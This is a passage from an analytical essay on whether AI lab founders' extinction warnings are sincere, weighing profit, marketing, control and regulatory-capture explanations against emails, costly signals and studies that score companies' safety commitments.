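But some warnings became stronger when the most money was at stake. In September 2026, weeks before Anthropic sold shares to the public, Evan Hubinger, head of its Alignment Science team, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that he put the chance of extinction within a decade at over 10%. He also said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control.

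Financial motives are more useful for explaining particular decisions, such as a choice between finishing a safety test and launching on time, than for explaining warnings. Money may affect what people do more than what they say, but then the financial explanation fits mild and strong warnings equally well, which makes it very hard to refute.

### Warnings that recruit, advertise or shape the rules

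A more cynical view is that builders warn because warnings are good for business. In the words of an Undark article, "Doomsaying is great marketing." On this view, a technology that could end human existence must be important, so businesses will fear being left behind without it, and politicians will fear that China will get it first. The linguist Emily Bender told the BBC that companies' alarms were part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). The science writer Philip Ball goes further in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calling extinction a story that the AI industry itself has imposed.

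If warnings are advertising, we would expect companies to make them loudest in public, and most often when launching products or raising money. OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 fits this fairly well, since the company briefed journalists under embargo and ended its announcement with a job advertisement. Many people read Hubinger's post as advertising too.

The founding emails don't fit the view that safety warnings are marketing. Ball's claim has the history backwards, because I. J. Good described the danger in 1965 and Legg was discussing it before he had a company. OpenAI's founders also left extinction out of their launch announcement, their main advertisement for recruits, evidently because they thought it would put people off. Other technology executives seem to have made the same calculation. Zuckerberg called Musk's fears hysterical, and Nadella said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried"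 about AGI arriving. Hubinger's post would also be strange marketing, since an advertiser might boast that a product is dangerously powerful but would hardly add that its makers don't know how to control it.

### A wish to control the technology

Builders may also want the power for themselves and cite the danger as a reason nobody else should have it. Brockman and Sutskever made this charge to Musk when they wrote that his terms would let him become a dictator if he chose to.

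Amodei once wrote that he disliked hearing AI leaders talk about their mission "like a prophet leading their people to salvation". *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026), a paper on AGI and corporate authority, argues that this criticism increases his own authority by making him look like a sober outsider while he describes a future that his company is helping to build. Some readers may respond to him that way, but the paper could just as easily have argued that boasting increased his authority, so nothing he wrote could have counted against its claim.

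How people handle votes and vetoes is better evidence of their motives than what they say about safety. Someone who wants control would probably object to a rival having power that he would accept for himself, and would resist any limit that outsiders can enforce. Musk's 2017 terms fit this pattern, especially the rule that would have let two of his directors keep the board small. Altman's 2015 plan fits less clearly, because he made himself one of five governors rather than the only one.

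The Charter's promise to stop competing and help a rival is hard to explain this way, though OpenAI has never had to keep it. So is Amodei's request that the government be able to block risky training, because that power would also cover Anthropic. Karpf thinks we don't need to settle what Amodei wants. If his warnings deserve to be taken seriously, that is a reason to stop trusting him with so much power, because a technology this dangerous should not depend on one executive's character, however good.

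### How the explanations combine

All four explanations can be true of one person. In 2017, Musk seems to have sincerely feared that Hassabis would control AGI. He also wanted a majority stake in the company that would compete with Hassabis. On a call, he talked about keeping the "moral high ground" while changing OpenAI's structure.

Arguing about a builder's one real motive is usually a waste of time. When safety, profit and ambition all favor the same action, we learn very little from it about which of them mattered. We learn more when they conflict, as when OpenAI had to choose between giving its superalignment team the computing power it had promised and using it for something else. Motives can also change, so a founder who started a laboratory out of fear in 2015 might be running it in 2026 mainly because he enjoys winning.

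### Private words and public words

A private warning is better evidence of sincerity than a public one, because an insincere person has less reason to give it. Suppose 100 of 200 founders sincerely fear AI and the other 100 don't. A founder picked at random then has a 50% chance of being sincere.

| What we learn about a founder | True of how many sincere founders | True of how many insincere founders | Chance that he is sincere |
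|---|---|---|---|
| He warned in private | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 60 ÷ 80 = 75% |
| He warned in public | 90 of 100 | 75 of 100 | 90 ÷ 165 = about 55% |
| He did not warn in private | 40 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 40 ÷ 120 = about 33% |

In this example, a sincere founder is three times as likely as an insincere one to warn in private, but only 1.2 times as likely to warn in public. A public warning hardly changes the estimate of a founder's sincerity, because most insincere founders make one too. Six independent public warnings would be about as strong as one private warning (1.2⁶ ≈ 3), but six speeches by the same executive with the same investors are much closer to one piece of evidence than to six.

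The starting estimate matters as well. A reader who thinks a founder is only 20% likely to be sincere should raise that to about 43% after seeing a private warning. Reasonable people who start with different estimates can therefore read the same email and disagree about whether its author is sincere.

Real emails are less clear-cut than this. Brockman's 2018 email to Musk was private, but he still had a reader to please, a donor who had demanded a commitment to the nonprofit. He had no such reader for his journal. We should also be careful with the last row of the table. A missing warning counts against a founder only if we would probably have seen it if he had written one, and two sides in a lawsuit selected which of the founders' correspondence was published.

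### Early statements, costly acts and expensive promises

Another test is whether people gave their warnings before they had anything to gain from them. Legg passes it most clearly, because he called AI potentially lethal around 2008, when he had no laboratory to promote and most researchers thought the subject was crazy. Altman's blog posts came about three months before he proposed OpenAI to Musk, though he was already running an investment firm. Early statements are good evidence of what someone believed at the time, but they can't show that he still believed it ten years later, when several billion dollars were at stake.

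More recent evidence can come from costly signals, which are statements or acts that an insincere person would be unlikely to make because they require a sacrifice. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". Axios reported that his post drew more than 110 million views. Sacks suggested that somebody had "orchestrated" the resignation, according to Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*. Even if Coxon had help with the publicity, he gave up his job. His resignation is evidence of his own beliefs, but it reveals little about those of the executives who stayed.

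Delay is the best evidence that the executives take their own warnings seriously. OpenAI lost research time to its two pauses in 2026. VandeHei and Allen report that Anthropic has also pushed back its release schedule and delayed pre-training its next model by six weeks (pre-training is the first main stage of building a model). Six weeks is a real sacrifice if competitors keep working, although outsiders can't tell whether the model would otherwise have been ready to train. By contrast, the laboratories gave up nothing simply by endorsing a slower pace in September, although Berkowitz described the endorsement as putting safety ahead of growth "even at a cost".

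Promises are the strictest test of safety language, because the speaker chose the standard and can't easily complain that it is unfair. A promise that involves no sacrifice is no help. OpenAI kept a difficult one when it paused in August 2026, as its safety rules required, but it apparently broke another about computing power for its superalignment team. Anthropic added the safeguards it had promised for Claude Opus 4, then removed its broader promise to pause, which it had never had to act on.

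By these tests, the founders' early fear was probably genuine. There is weaker evidence that it still determined their actions once caution required major sacrifices.

### A sincere builder can still be wrong

In *Dear AI Companies*, the computer scientist Cal Newport argues that the builders are in the wrong whether or not they are sincere. He asks what we would think if Ford announced that its pickup trucks might burst into flames, and that it could do nothing about this while less careful car makers existed. If AI companies believe their warnings, he argues, they must stop at once and use all their resources to stop everyone else. If they don't believe them, he says, they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders.

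He is right about the insincere company, but his argument about the sincere one overlooks a difference between Ford and an AI laboratory. Ford could save its own customers by halting production, whereas a laboratory that stopped would save nobody if a rival then built the same dangerous machine. Whether the laboratory should stop depends on whether its work makes a catastrophe more or less likely.

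The founders' sincere fear explains why they wanted to do something about AI, but it isn't evidence that starting another laboratory would help. A surgeon may honestly believe that an operation will save his patient and still be negligent if he never found out whether it works. If anything, people who think they are handling something that could kill everyone have a greater duty to check their reasoning. Newport's demand is too strong as a rule, but it's a fair response to builders who cite their own alarm as a justification.

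Sincere people can differ widely about existential risk. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used several language models to extract the reasoning behind 1,943 conclusions that guests reached on the Lex Fridman podcast. Of the 209 conclusions about existential risk, 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. The study paired the optimistic conclusions with the pessimistic ones and found a contradiction in 82% of the pairs. The disagreements came mainly from different forecasts and different beliefs about cause and effect. For example, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable, but disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure.

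The study covers guests on one programme, and it notes that what people say may not match their private reasoning. Still, it suggests that a builder and a critic may both be honest and share values, even though one of them is badly wrong about what will happen.

### Is extinction talk hype?

People who call extinction talk hype often confuse a claim about companies with a claim about AI. A danger may be real even if companies exaggerate it to sell their products. As Yudkowsky and Soares argue, the only way to find out is to study the technology, and the motives of chief executives are a distraction.

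The claim about companies is worth testing separately. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, examined it as part of what they call the Distraction Argument. They drew it from a 2023 editorial in *Nature* and from critics including the AI researchers Timnit Gebru and Melanie Mitchell, the philosopher David Thorstad and Nick Clegg, then at Meta. The argument has two premises. Talk of extinction has certain effects, and if it has them, it distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. The philosophers assessed four effects:

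- More hype and investment. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they found no evidence that extinction talk was the cause. They thought it simpler to suppose that ChatGPT attracted the money and also made people more worried.
- Executives who dominate the policy debate and ask to regulate themselves. They answered that executives do this in many industries. Tobacco and energy companies did it while playing down the risks of their products.
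- Companies that steer discussion towards the future. In 2024, whistleblowers complained that OpenAI's agreements kept staff from telling regulators about safety risks. This would be odd behaviour for a company that wanted everyone talking about them.
- Politicians who write laws about future AI instead of present harms. California's governor vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk in 2024, but signed several on current problems such as deepfakes.

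They also doubted the second premise, because attention to one danger can increase attention to others. They conceded some trade-offs. For instance, removing biased material from training data may do nothing to prevent extinction.

This is a good reply to anyone who blames the investment boom on extinction talk, but a weaker defence of the companies. The philosophers found no evidence that the talk attracted money, but they cite no study that measured how investors respond to it. They also assessed the effects of the whole debate, and a company could use fear in its sales pitch without changing those effects much. Risto Uuk, a co-author, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, so the paper isn't entirely neutral.

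Other critics worry more about power than about investment. According to *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), Meredith Whittaker, who runs the messaging service Signal, and the scholar Shoshana Zuboff think stories about a machine takeover divert attention from the wealth and computing power that a few companies already hold. The paper classifies concentration of power as an observable risk and misaligned superintelligence as a speculative one.

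The founding emails partly support these critics. Concentrated power was a real danger, and the founders were arguing about it in 2017, before they had a product. But the emails also show that they worried about who would control AI because they expected it to become so powerful, so their fear of superintelligence didn't distract them from the danger of concentrated power.

### The charge of regulatory capture

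Regulatory capture happens when rules end up serving the companies they are supposed to restrain. Sacks made this accusation against the law Amodei proposed in November 2026. He wrote that the plan would impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and that it wouldn't work at all for the many small custom models that businesses use.

Safety rules can favour large companies because a fixed compliance cost takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. Suppose that complying with a rule costs any company $10 million a year. That is 0.05% of revenue for a laboratory that earns $20 billion, and 25% for a start-up that earns $40 million. The laboratory could sincerely support the rule on safety grounds and still profit if the start-up gives up. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) makes a similar point about licences and limits on computing power, but adds that the effect depends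 on how governments design them.

Amodei's main answer is that his proposals exempt small companies. He argued in a post on X that Anthropic tries to support rules that slow the leading labs and help their challengers. California's SB 53, a safety law that Anthropic backed, applies in full only to developers with at least $500 million in revenue, so the start-up in the example would avoid most of the cost. Amodei also compared good regulation to a court system, which can seem stuffy and elitist but protects vulnerable people better than mob justice.

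An exemption like this answers most of what Sacks says about small custom models if Congress writes it into the law, but it doesn't remove the problem completely. Lawfare notes that start-ups dispute Amodei's account of how the rules affect them. Amodei also supports testing open-weight models as they get closer to the frontier, which is when they begin to threaten Anthropic's business. VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates worry about small models too, especially ones that people can download and strip of their safeguards. Exempting those models may leave a real danger unaddressed, but covering them would strengthen Sacks's objection.

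OpenAI's record in Europe also fits poorly with the theory that it wanted regulation as a barrier against competitors. A large company with that aim should have welcomed strict rules, but OpenAI lobbied in 2022 to keep its general-purpose systems out of the EU AI Act's high-risk category.

Sacks had offered an alternative in September. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that he told the laboratories to slow down without asking for anything in return, and to rely on product liability instead of government approval. This is a good test of sincerity, because slowing down alone puts a company at a disadvantage. As a policy, it has two gaps. A less careful company may overtake the one that slows down. Liability also makes companies pay for harm only after it happens, so it is little use against a disaster larger than everything the company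 owns.

In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) wants regulation but doesn't want to leave it to Anthropic and OpenAI. This seems the best response to the risk of regulatory capture. The companies know things that legislators need to learn, which is a reason to question them closely but not to let them write the law.

### Do companies keep their safety commitments?

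Two studies have tried to replace arguments about motive with scores. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked at 16 companies, most of which signed the eight commitments in 2023. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had outsiders test its models. A company scored a point for each indicator that its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed it had met.

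In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' written policies for managing catastrophic risks. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

| | Wang and colleagues | Stelling and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What they scored | Companies' public evidence that they had kept their promises | The content of written safety policies |
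| Highest score | OpenAI, 83% | Anthropic, 34% |
| Lowest score | Apple, 13% | Cohere, 8% |
| Typical score | 53% (mean) | 18% (median) |

The percentages in the two columns measure different things, so the table doesn't show that companies behave better than their policies require.

In the study of the White House commitments, companies scored worst on protecting model weights from theft. The average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. But a zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and a company may have good reasons not to publish its security details. Some of the companies also develop few or no models, and Apple didn't sign until July 2024, so it had only about five months to produce evidence.

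The method can also be too generous. OpenAI got the highest score for a period in which it closed its superalignment team, reportedly without having given the team the computing power it had promised. That promise wasn't one of the eight commitments, and the researchers deliberately ignored press reports and leaks. A company that publishes a lot about safety will therefore score well, even if former staff contradict its account.

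Stelling and colleagues avoid some of these problems by judging only the text, but a company can ignore a good policy or be more careful than a poor one requires. They acknowledge this, and that scoring involves subjective judgement. Their standard is demanding, since aviation and nuclear power had decades to develop their rules. But a company that matched the best of its competitors on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so inexperience can't fully explain the low scores.

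The most worrying finding is that, for loss of control, the policies mostly describe research that still needs doing rather than safeguards the companies have ready. Several of these companies' founders had been warning about that risk for years. Many policies also use phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions like pausing development, and several companies measure their risk against their competitors'. If every company does that, they can all lower their standards together without breaking a promise.

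Some of these promises now have legal force. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, though what counts as a violation is still unclear. The fine is tiny for companies of this size. The law also gives them a reason to keep their frameworks vague, because a framework that promises very little is hard to violate.
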